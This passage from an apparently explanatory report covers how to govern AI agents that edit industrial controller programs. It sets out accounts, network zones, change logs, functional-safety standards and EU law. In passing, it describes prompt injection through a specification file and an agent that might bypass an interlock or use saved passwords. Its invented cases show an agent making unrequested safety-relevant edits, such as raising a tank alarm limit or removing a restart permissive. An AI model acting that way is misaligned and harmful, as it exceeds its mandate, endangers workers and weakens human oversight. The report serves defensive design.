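This protects tested blocks well, but it also stops the agent from seeing how they work. An agent that can't read `FB_Conveyor` may guess what `Release` does and connect it wrongly. The lock also covers only the block, so the agent could still bypass the interlock by writing directly to the motor output from another program. If the tool offers write protection that leaves the code readable, that is the better choice for an agent.

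Controllers have their own accounts and passwords. ABB, for example, manages a controller's users separately from the project's users, and grants rights to objects on the controller only to groups. On Phoenix Contact's controllers, the role used at login determines what a user may do, according to the company's *Network Security*. A user who hasn't logged in can only log in. According to its *User roles and their rights*, a role has no access to the controller's web pages unless a table lists it.

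Controller accounts are a stronger barrier than project rights because the controller checks them itself. They still work even if the agent, the tool server or the engineering computer does something it shouldn't. But the agent may be able to use an account's password if the engineering tool has saved it or an engineer has typed it into a comment or a chat. CISA recommends a vault, which is software that stores such credentials and changes them regularly.

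Since V17, TIA Portal has shown a security wizard that leads programmers through the protection settings whenever they insert a controller, according to Pegaia (2024), a contributor to Siemens' support forum. An agent that adds controllers from a spreadsheet may not go through this wizard, so a reviewer should check the protection settings on every controller the agent has added.

### A working copy, and a separate download

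In version control, an agent edits a working copy called a branch, and its changes enter the approved project only when somebody merges them.

Branches suit text files best. According to Devicebase, TIA Portal V21 can connect to the version-control systems Git and SVN for program components. A branch with only the programs leaves out the drive limits and network settings that an agent can also change, so the plant may have to copy the whole project. Merging is also risky because the Openness import described earlier can lose start values. Someone should compile and test the merged project again, even if the branch passed every test.

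Editing and downloading should need different accounts. An agent that needs to test its code must be able to load it somewhere. The tool server of Tu and colleagues can load, start and stop programs, read live variables and force inputs. These are ordinary test functions on a simulated controller, but on one that runs a press, a forced input could hide the fact that a guard is open. The agent's account should therefore work only on the simulator.

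The four levels in Fraunhofer's assistant already separate compilation from deployment, but only within the chat software. Separate accounts keep the two apart even if that software has a fault.

CISA also recommends multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, for changes to the logic of critical systems. The second proof has to be something the agent can't supply, so a code shown on the engineering computer's screen is a poor choice if the agent can read that screen. CISA mentions physical access as a common second factor in existing plants, and an engineer who has to stand next to the machine can also see whether anyone is working on it.

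These measures ensure that a person decides to download each change, at a time when the machine is ready, but that person can still download a bad one.

### The mode switch

Some controllers have a key switch. On many Rockwell models, the "run" position makes the controller reject downloads and program edits, "program" stops the machine and accepts them, and "remote" leaves the choice to the software. If the switch is in "run" and the key is kept in a cabinet, no agent can change the program, whatever permissions its account has. On other controllers the switch only starts and stops the program, so plant staff have to check the manual.

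The switch has no effect on the project files, so a dangerous edit can remain there until somebody turns the key for another reason. People also leave the switch in the wrong position, because "remote" saves them from walking to the controller. Trisis, which CISA lists among the malware written for industrial systems, became known through a 2017 attack in which staff had left the key switches of the affected safety controllers in the position that allows programming.

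### Network zones

IEC 62443 is the main series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. A firewall or similar device controls what passes through each conduit.

An agent that uses a cloud model doesn't fit easily into such a plan. CISA describes the traffic of well-separated control networks as mostly one-way, with data leaving the network and very little entering it. A cloud agent needs a two-way connection because every request requires an answer. For security software with a similar problem, CISA suggests a server in a buffer zone that fetches updates and passes them on. This doesn't work for a conversation with a model, which can't wait the way updates can.

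The best solution is probably to keep the agent outside the control network altogether:

1. The plant sends a copy of the project to an engineering zone with the agent, the engineering tool and a simulator. The only way out of this zone to the internet leads to the model's service.
2. After review, software signs the approved version, which adds a code that becomes invalid if anyone alters the file.
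3. The signed files pass to a download station inside the control network. This computer has no internet connection and no agent, and it accepts only files with a valid signature.

The plant then needs a second computer and perhaps a second licence for the engineering tool. Many engineers instead carry one laptop, connected to both the office Wi-Fi and the machine. An agent running on that laptop connects the internet to the controllers, bypassing the firewalls between them.

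CISA also advises against directly connecting the login systems of the office and control networks. An engineer's office account, which often also gives access to the cloud agent, should therefore not give access to the controllers.

Zones limit who can connect to a controller, but they don't check what is in a file. If the agent writes a faulty interlock and the reviewer misses it, the fault reaches the machine with a valid signature. CISA also warns that people can bypass a network's isolation, for example with a USB stick, or misconfigure the equipment that separates its parts. Stricter separation also slows urgent repairs, so the plant has to plan for them.

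### Local models and confidential data

Kersting and colleagues developed their local model because Mitsubishi Electric and its customers don't trust cloud providers with project data. When the model used retrieval, 86% of its programs compiled.

However, all the versions with retrieval used a cloud service from OpenAI to compute the embeddings for searching the manuals and examples. The text of a request therefore went to OpenAI even when the local model wrote the answer. Without retrieval, 73% of the local model's programs compiled. A plant could replace the cloud service with a local one, but Kersting and colleagues didn't report how well that would work. Anyone who buys a "local" agent should ask about every component that handles project text, including the search, the error reports and the licence check.

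A local model is as vulnerable to prompt injection as a cloud model, and perhaps more so if it is small. Tu and colleagues, whose system runs on in-house models, point out that a company still has to control who inside it can see the code, the model's inputs and the test records.

The vendors' assurances about cloud data, described earlier, leave some points open that the contract should settle. A promise not to train on the data, for example, doesn't specify how long or in which country the provider stores it, or which employees and subcontractors can read it. A machine builder should also check its contracts with customers, since the control code may contain the customers' trade secrets as well as the builder's own.

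The plant can limit what could leak by giving the agent less data. The agent doesn't need the whole tag table to change one interlock, and it never needs passwords, the addresses of remote-access equipment or the customer's name. But removing too much makes the agent worse at its job, because without the tag descriptions it has to guess which sensor is which.

### The record of each change

When a belt starts unexpectedly at night, somebody has to find out which edit caused it and where the edit came from. A record for the run-on timer could contain these entries:

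| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | The complete conversation, starting with "let the second belt run on for two seconds" |
| Material the agent read | `Line`, `FB_Conveyor`, the tag table and version 4 of the line specification |
| Software | Versions of the agent, the model, the tool server and any instruction files |
| Edits | Old and new text of each object, with a hash of the whole project before and after |
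| Refusals | Every action that the software or a person blocked |
| Tests | Simulator recordings and verdicts for the final version |
| Approval | Who approved the plan and the result, when, and what they checked |
| Download | Who loaded which version into which controller, and when |

The list of material the agent read matters most after a suspected prompt injection. If version 4 of the specification contains an injected instruction, plant staff can find every other change made after an agent read that file for the task. The model version matters because a cloud provider can replace a model, and the same request may then produce different code. Repeated refusals can be an early sign that something has misled the agent.

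The products don't keep a complete record for the company. According to Rockwell Automation, a user's colleagues can't see their conversations with the Copilot, and the user can delete single exchanges or the whole history. This protects the privacy of an engineer who asks a basic question, but the company needs its own copy of any conversation that led to a change. With Siemens' earlier copilot, users could export chats and a company could switch on logging, according to Antomatix. The logging came with a notice that chats may contain sensitive information, so the logs need protection. Devicebase reports that TIA Portal V21 logs engineering changes automatically. Such a log helps to tell an agent's edits from a person's if they have different accounts.

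Software outside the agent should record the agent's actions, and the agent's account shouldn't be able to change that record. CISA recommends recording all sessions with privileged access and sending the logs out of the control network over a one-way connection, so that an intruder can't enter through it. Controllers often log very little, which makes the record on the engineering side more important.

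Even a complete record doesn't show why a model chose one edit over another. The model can generate an explanation afterwards, but that is new text and may not describe what led to the edit.

### Is the machine running the approved program?

Approval has little value if the controller runs a different program from the approved one. A technician may have changed the program from a laptop, an online change may have disappeared at the last restart, or somebody may have loaded the wrong branch. Regularly comparing the program on the controller with the approved version finds all of these.

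Where a plant has no development system for testing backups, CISA recommends checking them with file hashes, checksums and engineering software that compares a backup with the running code. A plant can use the same methods every night. An account with read-only access to the controllers fetches the running programs, and ordinary software compares them with the approved versions. The agent has no part in this because it would be checking its own work.

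The comparison has to cover start values and drive limits as well as code, because changing one of them can be as dangerous as changing an interlock. It also has to cover the copy that the controller loads at the next restart, which on some controllers can differ from the running program. Some differences are harmless, because operators adjust speeds and set points during normal work. If the comparison lists fifty of these every morning, people will stop reading it. The plant should therefore decide which values operators may change, and within what range, and report only the other differences.

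When the comparison finds a difference, the approved version isn't necessarily the right one, because the technician may have fixed a real fault. Someone has to decide whether to add the change to the approved project or remove it from the machine, and the agent shouldn't start new work on that program until that is done.

### Going back to the old version

CISA advises making a full backup immediately before and after every configuration change. For controllers, the backup should include the logic, the list of inputs and outputs, the start values and any other settings the device's manual specifies. Some devices allow only a partial backup, and some must be backed up by hand. The engineer should check for these limits before the agent changes the device.

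Restoring the old files doesn't restore the state of the machine. If the new run-on timer has left goods pressed against the stopped belt, the old program will start with the goods still there. A full download also resets most variables, so the controller may no longer have a record of where each pallet is. If the agent changed both the control program and a drive's torque limit, the engineer has to restore both, because nobody has tested the old program with the new limit.

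CISA recommends regularly testing restores on a development system and keeping licensed copies of the engineering software on site. A plant that uses a cloud-based engineering tool should know how it would restore a controller if its internet connection were down.

Staff need a way to bypass the usual approvals in an emergency. If a line stops at night, the technician on duty must be able to reload the last approved version without waiting for two engineers to sign off. CISA suggests short-lived emergency accounts with strict logging. No agent should have access to such an account, because the person who uses it accepts responsibility for the machine at that moment.

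### Roles and rights for one plant

The table applies these rules to standard control code in an imaginary plant with two conveyor lines, a small controls team and a technician on each shift. The next section covers safety functions, which need tighter limits, and the one after that covers official guidance from December 2025 on AI in OT. In a small plant one person may hold several of the human roles, but the agent should still not hold the account that approves changes.

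| Role | Approved project | Working copy | Simulator | Plant controllers | Accounts and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answering questions | Reads one assigned project | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Agent making an edit | Reads one assigned project | Edits the object types needed for the task, until the task ends | Loads programs and forces inputs | No access | No access; other software logs every tool call |
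| Test and comparison software | Reads | Reads | Loads programs and forces inputs | Reads for the nightly comparison | Adds log entries |
| Engineer who requests the change | Reads | Edits | Full use | Reads | Reads logs |
| Reviewer | Merges and signs approved changes | Reads | Full use | Reads | Reads logs |
| Engineer responsible for downloads | Reads | Reads | Full use | Downloads signed versions, at the machine and with a second proof of identity | Reads logs |
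| Technician on shift | Reads | No access | No access | Reads; reloads the last approved version with an emergency account | No access |
| Machine builder, working remotely | Reads the files for its own machine | Edits the files for its own machine | Full use | Connects at an agreed time while a plant engineer watches | No access |
| Administrator | No access | No access | No access | Manages accounts but doesn't download | Manages accounts; can't alter or delete logs |

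## May an agent work on safety functions?

An agent can usefully explain a safety program, compare its documents and propose tests. It shouldn't write or edit the program unless engineers check the result independently of the agent. Functional-safety standards require evidence of how a program was developed, and a language model provides little of it. Keeping the agent out of the safety program doesn't fully protect people, because their safety can also depend on alarms, start conditions and screens in the ordinary project.

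### How functional safety differs from ordinary control

Work on a safety function starts with a hazard analysis. If workers can reach the roller where goods pass from the second conveyor to the first, and the roller can draw in a hand, the team assesses how severe the injury would be, how often people are near the roller and whether they could pull back in time. The team might then add a guard door and a safety function that stops both belts when somebody opens the door. A safety requirements specification records what the function must do and how quickly.

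The team also gives the function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits its probability of failing dangerously. The table shows the limits as listed in *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards*, a paper by Germinario, Fernández and Blanco from the physics laboratory CERN.

| Level | Function rarely needed: average probability that it fails when needed | Function needed often or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
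|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such guard doors would expect about one dangerous failure a year. The limit applies to the whole chain, from the door switch through the controller to the contactors that cut the motor's power.

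IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and other standards adapt it to particular industries. IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries. Machine builders use IEC 62061, which also uses SILs, or ISO 13849, which uses performance levels from a to e. Level e is comparable to SIL 3.

Safety programs usually run on fail-safe controllers, which test themselves and switch to a safe state when they detect a fault. According to Germinario and colleagues, a fail-safe Siemens controller fails slightly more often than a similar standard model (every 24.5 years on average, compared with 27.7), but at most 1% of its failures are both dangerous and undetected. The self-tests cover the hardware, the operating system and the firmware, but not the engineer's program, so a certified controller will still carry out a wrong line of safety code.

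The separate safety program can share a device with the ordinary program. Siemens' *Programming Guideline for S7-1200/1500* (2018) describes fail-safe controllers that hold both, with an additional software package for the safety part. For process plants, IEC 61511 calls for languages with a limited set of operations, such as restricted ladder or function block diagrams. The larger runtime tests described earlier didn't cover these languages.

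Finally, someone who didn't develop the system assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher safety integrity levels, up to an assessor from a separate organisation. An agent that tests its own code doesn't meet this requirement.

### Which evidence does IEC 61508 require of a tool?

Hardware wears out and fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate. A software fault is present from the start and appears whenever certain inputs trigger it. EL-Sayed (2024) explains in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, that such systematic faults can enter at any stage, from the specification to a later modification. He notes that software needs a qualitative assessment because engineers can't measure its failure rate as they can a relay's.

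IEC 61508 therefore regulates how engineers develop software. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says that over 200 requirements in the standard contribute to 16 desirable properties, such as correctness, predictability and the ability to be safely modified. Engineers use evidence from every stage of a program's development to show that it has these properties. Analog Devices leaves open whether they will still be able to do this for AI-generated software.

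The standard also covers the software tools that engineers use and sorts them into three classes by the harm a faulty tool could do.

| Class | Possible effect of a fault in the tool | Examples from EL-Sayed | Comparable work by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the executable program | Text editor, design tool that doesn't generate code | Explaining a block to a new colleague |
| T2 | Testers miss a fault in the program | Static analysis, test generator | Writing tests or checking code |
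| T3 | The tool puts a fault into the program | Optimising compiler | Writing or editing safety code |

The last column is an interpretation, because the current edition dates from 2010 and was not written with agents in mind. Having an engineer paste in the agent's code by hand would not change the agent's class, since T3 includes tools that contribute to the executable program indirectly. A vendor might argue that the agent only suggests text, as an editor does, but the design tools in EL-Sayed's T1 examples are those that don't generate code.

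Users must justify their choice of a T3 tool and have evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. They must also document how they validated it and qualify each new version. A compiler can meet these requirements because its documentation defines what each line of source code means. No comparable document defines the correct ladder diagram for every request an engineer might type. A cloud provider may also replace the model without the user noticing, and the tool would then need to be qualified again. A local model can stay unchanged for years, which avoids this problem, but it still lacks a specification of the correct output for each request.

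EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition because the evidence it demands for T2 and T3 tools doesn't increase with the SIL. He also describes a draft third edition with four levels of required confidence in a tool, based on the harm the tool could cause and the user's chances of detecting its errors. A code generator used where the safety impact is highest needs level 4 if no checks would detect its errors, but only level 1 if checks on the generated code itself would detect them.

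This could make it easier to use an agent, provided the checks detect its errors. Analog Devices expects the new edition in late 2026 or early 2027, and the final rules may differ from the 2024 draft.

### Can tests replace a controlled process?

Supporters of AI-written safety code can point out that the model never runs in the controller. The code it writes stays fixed, like code from a person, and engineers can read it, test it and run it through a model checker. A company relies on training, review and tests, not tool qualification, to deal with a new programmer's mistakes, and it could treat an agent's draft the same way.

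Opponents reply that tests can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that the standards demand. EL-Sayed gives the calculation. If a program failed at random, on average once in *T* hours, a test of *t* hours would reveal a failure with this probability:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

For *T* = 1 million hours, the stricter end of SIL 1, and 95% confidence, *t* is about 3 million hours, or over 340 years, without a single failure. For 99% confidence it is 4.6 million hours. Each higher SIL multiplies the time by ten. Any edit creates a new program, so the test would have to start again. The opponents conclude that tests can't provide enough evidence and that the development process has to supply the rest. In their view, a process that relies on a model that changes without notice isn't controlled.

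The calculation is less discouraging for a function that is rarely needed, because it depends on how many times the function has worked when needed. By the same reasoning, about 30,000 successful demands would support the stricter end of SIL 3, and a simulator could run that many overnight. But simulated demands count only if they resemble those that will occur in the plant, since repeating the same one 30,000 times adds nothing. A very small function may not need statistics. If it has ten on/off inputs and no timers or memory, a tester can try all 1,024 combinations.

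Germinario and colleagues use this simplicity in a code generator for safety programs, which works without a language model. An engineer fills in a cause-and-effect matrix, a table with causes such as an open door in the rows and effects such as a stopped motor in the columns. For the conveyor, it could look like this, where X means that the cause triggers the effect:

| Cause | Stop belt 1 | Stop belt 2 |
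|---|---|---|
| Guard door open | X | X |
| Emergency stop pressed | X | X |

Fixed rules translate each column into a ladder diagram for TIA Portal. The generator isn't certified, and certification would be long and expensive, so the CERN team checks its output instead. Software derives test cases and formal properties from the same matrix, and the model checker PLCverif checks the finished program against them. The team used 19 matrices with over 350 variables to generate a program for a facility that tests superconducting magnets, and planned to install the program in a future upgrade.

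The checks can find a faulty translation but not a wrong entry in the matrix. If somebody forgets the X for belt 2, the program, the properties and the tests all omit it. An agent could help by drafting the matrix from a written description. Engineers would review the matrix, which is much easier to read than the ladder diagram, and conventional software would write the program. Nobody has yet shown how well this would work, but at least the language model would not write the code.

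The supporters' argument is convincing for small functions with a complete, approved specification and an independent check of every case. The opponents are right about larger programs with timers and stored states, because no practical test covers every case. Even for small functions, an agent may save little time, because writing a few rungs is quick compared with the analysis, checks and documents that are still necessary.

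For car software, *LLMs in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also recommends adding an automatic check of generated code against safety indicators before a human reviews it.

### What do AI standards, certifiers and vendors allow?

Standards for AI in functional safety are still incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design and develop safety functions. An engineering agent belongs to the third. As a technical report, the document describes risk factors and available methods but sets no requirements that a company could claim to meet.

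ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications, is meant to go further, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. Its published scope includes AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions, so it would also apply to an agent that only writes tests. Work on the requirements began in May 2024. The examples were still a committee draft in April 2026, when the comment period closed. Until the series is final, a company can use the drafts for orientation but can't treat them as agreed rules.

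The German certifier TÜV NORD states in *Trusted Tool* that a tool with serious effects on a safety function needs a high level of trust and must be qualified under the relevant standard. It lists a compiler toolchain from Green Hills among its certified products. The rule covers tools in general, but it suggests what the vendor of an AI agent would have to provide. EL-Sayed adds that the developers who use a tool are responsible for qualifying it, although the vendor can help with a package of evidence. A machine builder should therefore ask for such a package before using an agent on a safety program.

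Rockwell Automation bars its Copilot from modifying safety-related content. The product page for Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* doesn't mention safety programs, so a customer has to ask Siemens whether the agent can edit them. TIA Portal may not stop an agent from doing so, because Germinario and colleagues report that the software can import ladder and function block code from outside tools and compile it as a safety program. A password on the safety program is a sensible precaution, as long as the agent never receives the password.

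At least one company, the Austrian safety software supplier Neuron Automation, is developing an AI assistant that derives safety logic, tests and documents from requirements. According to *Transforma* (2026), a report by the Austrian funding agency FFG with text from the company, the developers want the results to be reproducible, understandable and controllable, which are qualities a certifier would look for. So far they are integrating the functions into their engineering tool as a prototype. The report mentions less effort and higher quality in first results but gives no figures.

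### How can an ordinary edit defeat protection?

An agent can make a plant more dangerous without opening the safety program. The following cases are invented.

Suppose a tank has an ordinary alarm that sounds at 80% full and a safety function that closes the inlet at 90%. The level rises by one percentage point a minute, so operators have ten minutes to react. They complain about too many alarms, and an engineer asks an agent to reduce the number. The agent raises the alarm limit to 89%, which leaves one minute. If the level gets too high once a year, operators used to correct it nine times out of ten, and the safety function fails one time in 20, the tank would have overflowed once in 200 years on average before the change. If operators can no longer react in time, it will overflow once in 20 years on average.

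The second case concerns a permissive, a condition that must hold before equipment may start. The ordinary program for the belt behind the guard door contains this line:

```
Run := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop AND GuardClosed;
```

Opening the door makes `Run` FALSE, and after the door closes, the belt stays off until somebody presses the start button. Operators find this annoying, so the agent separates the request from the door signal:

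```
RunRequest := (Start OR RunRequest) AND NOT Stop;
Run := RunRequest AND GuardClosed;
```

The belt still stops when the door opens, but `RunRequest` stays TRUE, so the belt restarts as soon as the door closes, perhaps while a technician is still behind it. A well-designed safety program would require a separate reset before it restores power to the motor. If the designers left that reset to the ordinary program, the agent has removed the protection, and a test that only opens the door would still pass.

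A screen can also mislead people. For example, a heavy roller might take eight seconds to stop, and its display might show "Stopped" when a speed sensor reads zero. If an agent rebuilds the screen and connects the text to the motor command instead, the display will show "Stopped" eight seconds too early, and a technician who trusts it may reach for a moving roller.

Drive settings affect safety because the position of a light curtain depends on how long the machine takes to stop. If an agent raises a machine's speed and the stopping time grows from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, a hand moving at 1.6 metres a second travels 16 centimetres further before the machine stops, so the curtain may now be too close to the machine.

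A rule like Rockwell's wouldn't necessarily prevent any of these edits, because they affect ordinary code, alarms, screens and drives. Many safety tools compute a checksum of the safety program to detect changes to it, but the checksum would stay the same in all four cases.

The review checklist that Tu and colleagues gave their agent covers part of this problem. It includes bypassed permissives, dangerous actuator positions during an alarm, and whether the equipment is safe after a fault or reset. An agent with this checklist might notice the changed restart, but it would be unlikely to know that the 80% limit gives operators time to prevent an overflow unless the project contains a note about it.

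The hazard analysis is the best source for such notes. When a team relies on an alarm, a start condition, a display or a speed limit in the ordinary project, the team can record that object by name. The agent's account then gets no write access to the listed objects, and any change to them goes to the person responsible for safety. An old machine may have no such list, so somebody would have to compile one before an agent edits the project.

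### Which tasks near safety are less contested?

Explaining an existing safety program is the least contested task, and Rockwell permits it. A maintenance engineer can ask the agent which conditions keep a guard function from resetting and then check the answer against the ladder diagram.

Agents can also propose tests, such as opening the guard door while the controller is starting up. A useless suggestion wastes a few minutes, but a good one may expose a fault that the team hadn't considered. Pro2Future (2025), an Austrian research centre, reports that its testing assistant wrote PLC test code with 93% correctness. But if the team relies on the agent's tests instead of designing its own, a test the agent omits can leave a fault undetected, so the team is in practice using the agent as a T2 tool.

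A separate assistant from Pro2Future, which answers questions about safety standards, passed an official functional-safety exam with 70% of its answers correct, enough for a certificate. Because the other 30% were wrong, such an assistant should name the clause behind each answer so that the engineer can look it up.

Using agents for hazard analysis is more contested, although it produces no code. Fraunhofer's *Safety engineering generative AI as a gap filler* argues that language models need to become more reliable before engineers use them for safety analysis, because the rest of development depends on that analysis. A missing hazard is also hard to notice in a long, well-written list. A team can reduce this risk by writing its own list first, then asking the agent only for hazards the team overlooked.

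Agents are perhaps most useful for documentation. According to FFG's report, engineers often produce requirements, programs, tests and safety evidence separately and then match them by hand. An agent can compare these documents and point out, for example, that the specification lists six guard doors but the test report lists only five. An engineer can confirm this in a minute. Statements that a test took place should still come from the test records.

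## What do law, standards and official guidance require, and who is liable?

The main EU and US rules regulate machines, software products and workplaces but don't mention AI agents that edit controller projects, so companies have to work out how the rules apply to these agents. The closest official text is advice on AI in industrial plants, and much of it concerns AI that helps run a plant rather than program it.

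### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC (CISA's Australian counterpart) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote it for critical infrastructure, such as power and water utilities. It is advice, not law, but a court or an insurer might use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

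The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks, the training that staff need and how the developer secured the system.
2. Consider whether AI suits the particular use, given the plant's data, its vendors and the simpler alternatives.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, security checks and tests.
4. Build in human oversight and a way to continue safely when the AI fails.

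The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. An agent that drafts an interlock for an engineer to review doesn't make the final decision. But the agent in the previous section made a safety decision when it raised the tank's alarm limit without being asked.

Under guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, humans are responsible for functional safety. If an AI system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the plant's existing change-approval procedure. This works well for an agent that edits a copy of a project. The agencies are more cautious about AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If AI updates control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes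 of state to trigger human intervention.

The table compares how the main recommendations apply to a design-time agent and to AI in a running plant.

| Recommendation | Agent that edits a project | AI in a running plant |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor discloses its AI features, where the models run, and any sign that the AI can give improper advice | Applies fully, for example if the vendor learns that its agent mishandles timers | Applies fully |
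| The operator can switch AI features off | Applies fully | Applies fully |
| Tests start on dedicated equipment and become more realistic before the system enters production | The plant tests the agent once and then every change it makes | The plant tests the AI system itself |
| Logs record the AI under its own identity | Needs a separate account | Needs a separate identity for each system |
| The plant returns to conventional automation or manual control if the AI performs badly | The machine contains no AI to switch off, so the plant needs the old program and engineers who can work without the agent | Essential |
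| Staff monitor the AI for declining accuracy, delays and false alarms | Matters mainly when the vendor replaces the model | Essential |

The agencies expect language models to work mostly in business networks, on data exported from the plant. But they note that vendors are starting to build devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control", and warn that an opaque product may alter normal engineering workflows without the customer knowing. They add that current AI standards are mostly written for office IT. IEC 62443 and the functional-safety standards were written for industry, but not for AI agents.

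### Four EU laws and their dates

| Law | What it regulates | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | AI systems, according to their risk | High-risk rules from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Machines and their safety components, including software | From 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) | Security of hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
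| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software | Products supplied after 9 December 2026, the deadline for national laws |

The AI Act's dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where most of the Act's own requirements don't apply directly. Before this change, the builder of a machine with high-risk AI would have had to meet the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

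The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French workplace safety organisation EUROGIP, a manufacturer should therefore not need two conformity assessments. EUROGIP adds that this depends on what the new rules contain. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to take the state of science and technology into account to avoid liability.

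Whether or not an agent is high-risk, almost every company that uses one at work must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI competently. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. But a plant that lets people approve SCL code they can't read would find it hard to argue that it had taken the duty seriously.

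### Is the agent itself a high-risk AI system?

The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The finished conveyor program follows fixed rules, so it does not become an AI system just because an AI system wrote it. The agent still has to be classified.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for classifying AI connected with regulated products as high-risk. First, the AI must be such a product or a safety component of one. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. The Commission applies the second condition to machines on the Machinery Regulation's list of riskier products, even if the builder can avoid the outside check by following harmonised standards. The list includes some hand-loaded metal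 presses, certain woodworking saws and logic units for safety functions, but not ordinary conveyors. In most conveyor projects, the agent is therefore not high-risk under these conditions, whatever it does.

For a press, the answer depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Omnibus defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

One argument against treating the agent as a safety component is that it isn't part of the machine. The European Commission reads the term as covering only things that are part of a regulated product or intended to become part of one. The agent stays on the engineer's computer or in the cloud, and the press works the same if somebody uninstalls it. Another argument is that an agent has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and vendors sell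 these agents mainly to save engineers' time. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or automation is not a safety component. The legislators said they wanted to stop the high-risk category from growing beyond what the risk justified.

An agent that edits controller projects could be a safety component under the other half of the definition. The European Union's Omnibus adds that AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" are safety components, even if their provider sells them as assistance or automation. An agent that writes a wrong interlock for a press can endanger an operator. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as failures, and its draft covers AI supplied as an add-on or a remote service. In its gas boiler example, AI that only optimises combustion can still be a safety component if its failure could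 produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire.

In that example, though, the AI influences the flame while the boiler is running. When an agent writes a faulty interlock, an engineer has to compile, test and download the code before it can hurt anyone. The Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, and a vendor could argue that these steps break the link between the agent's mistake and the injury. That argument is weaker if the vendor encourages customers to skip those steps.

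None of the examples for regulated products in the European Commission's draft guidelines is a tool that writes control code. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

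The better reading is that an agent that only writes conventional code, which people then test and load, isn't a safety component. Otherwise an AI tool that calculates the thickness of a steel beam would be one too, and the word "component" would mean very little. An agent that stays connected to the press and adjusts the press's program during production could be a safety component, because it would influence the hazard directly.

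Under the AI Act, an AI system's intended purpose depends on its sales material as well as its manual. The European Commission considers an exclusion in the terms of service insufficient if the product's presentation promotes the excluded use. A vendor that advertises an agent for safety programs therefore has a weaker case that this use is excluded than a vendor that blocks edits to them, as Rockwell does with its Copilot.

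Utilities also have to consider a second route into the high-risk category, which doesn't depend on a third-party assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May says it covers safety components used to manage and operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies such as water, gas and heating. Editing a pump program offline is design work, so this category probably doesn't cover it either. But Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that the draft guidelines extend to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An agent that reads live pressures, changes the pump program and downloads it to the controller would be much harder to exclude.

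For this category, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says that systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect a municipal waterworks.

An integrator can also take on the duties of an AI provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose agent in a way that makes the agent high-risk, for example by selling it as a supervisor for a running press.

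### When does an edit make the plant owner a manufacturer?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, contains a definition of "substantial modification" that covers digital changes as well as physical ones. It makes no difference whether a person or an agent wrote the edit. A change to a machine already on the market or in service is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

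- the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk
- it makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

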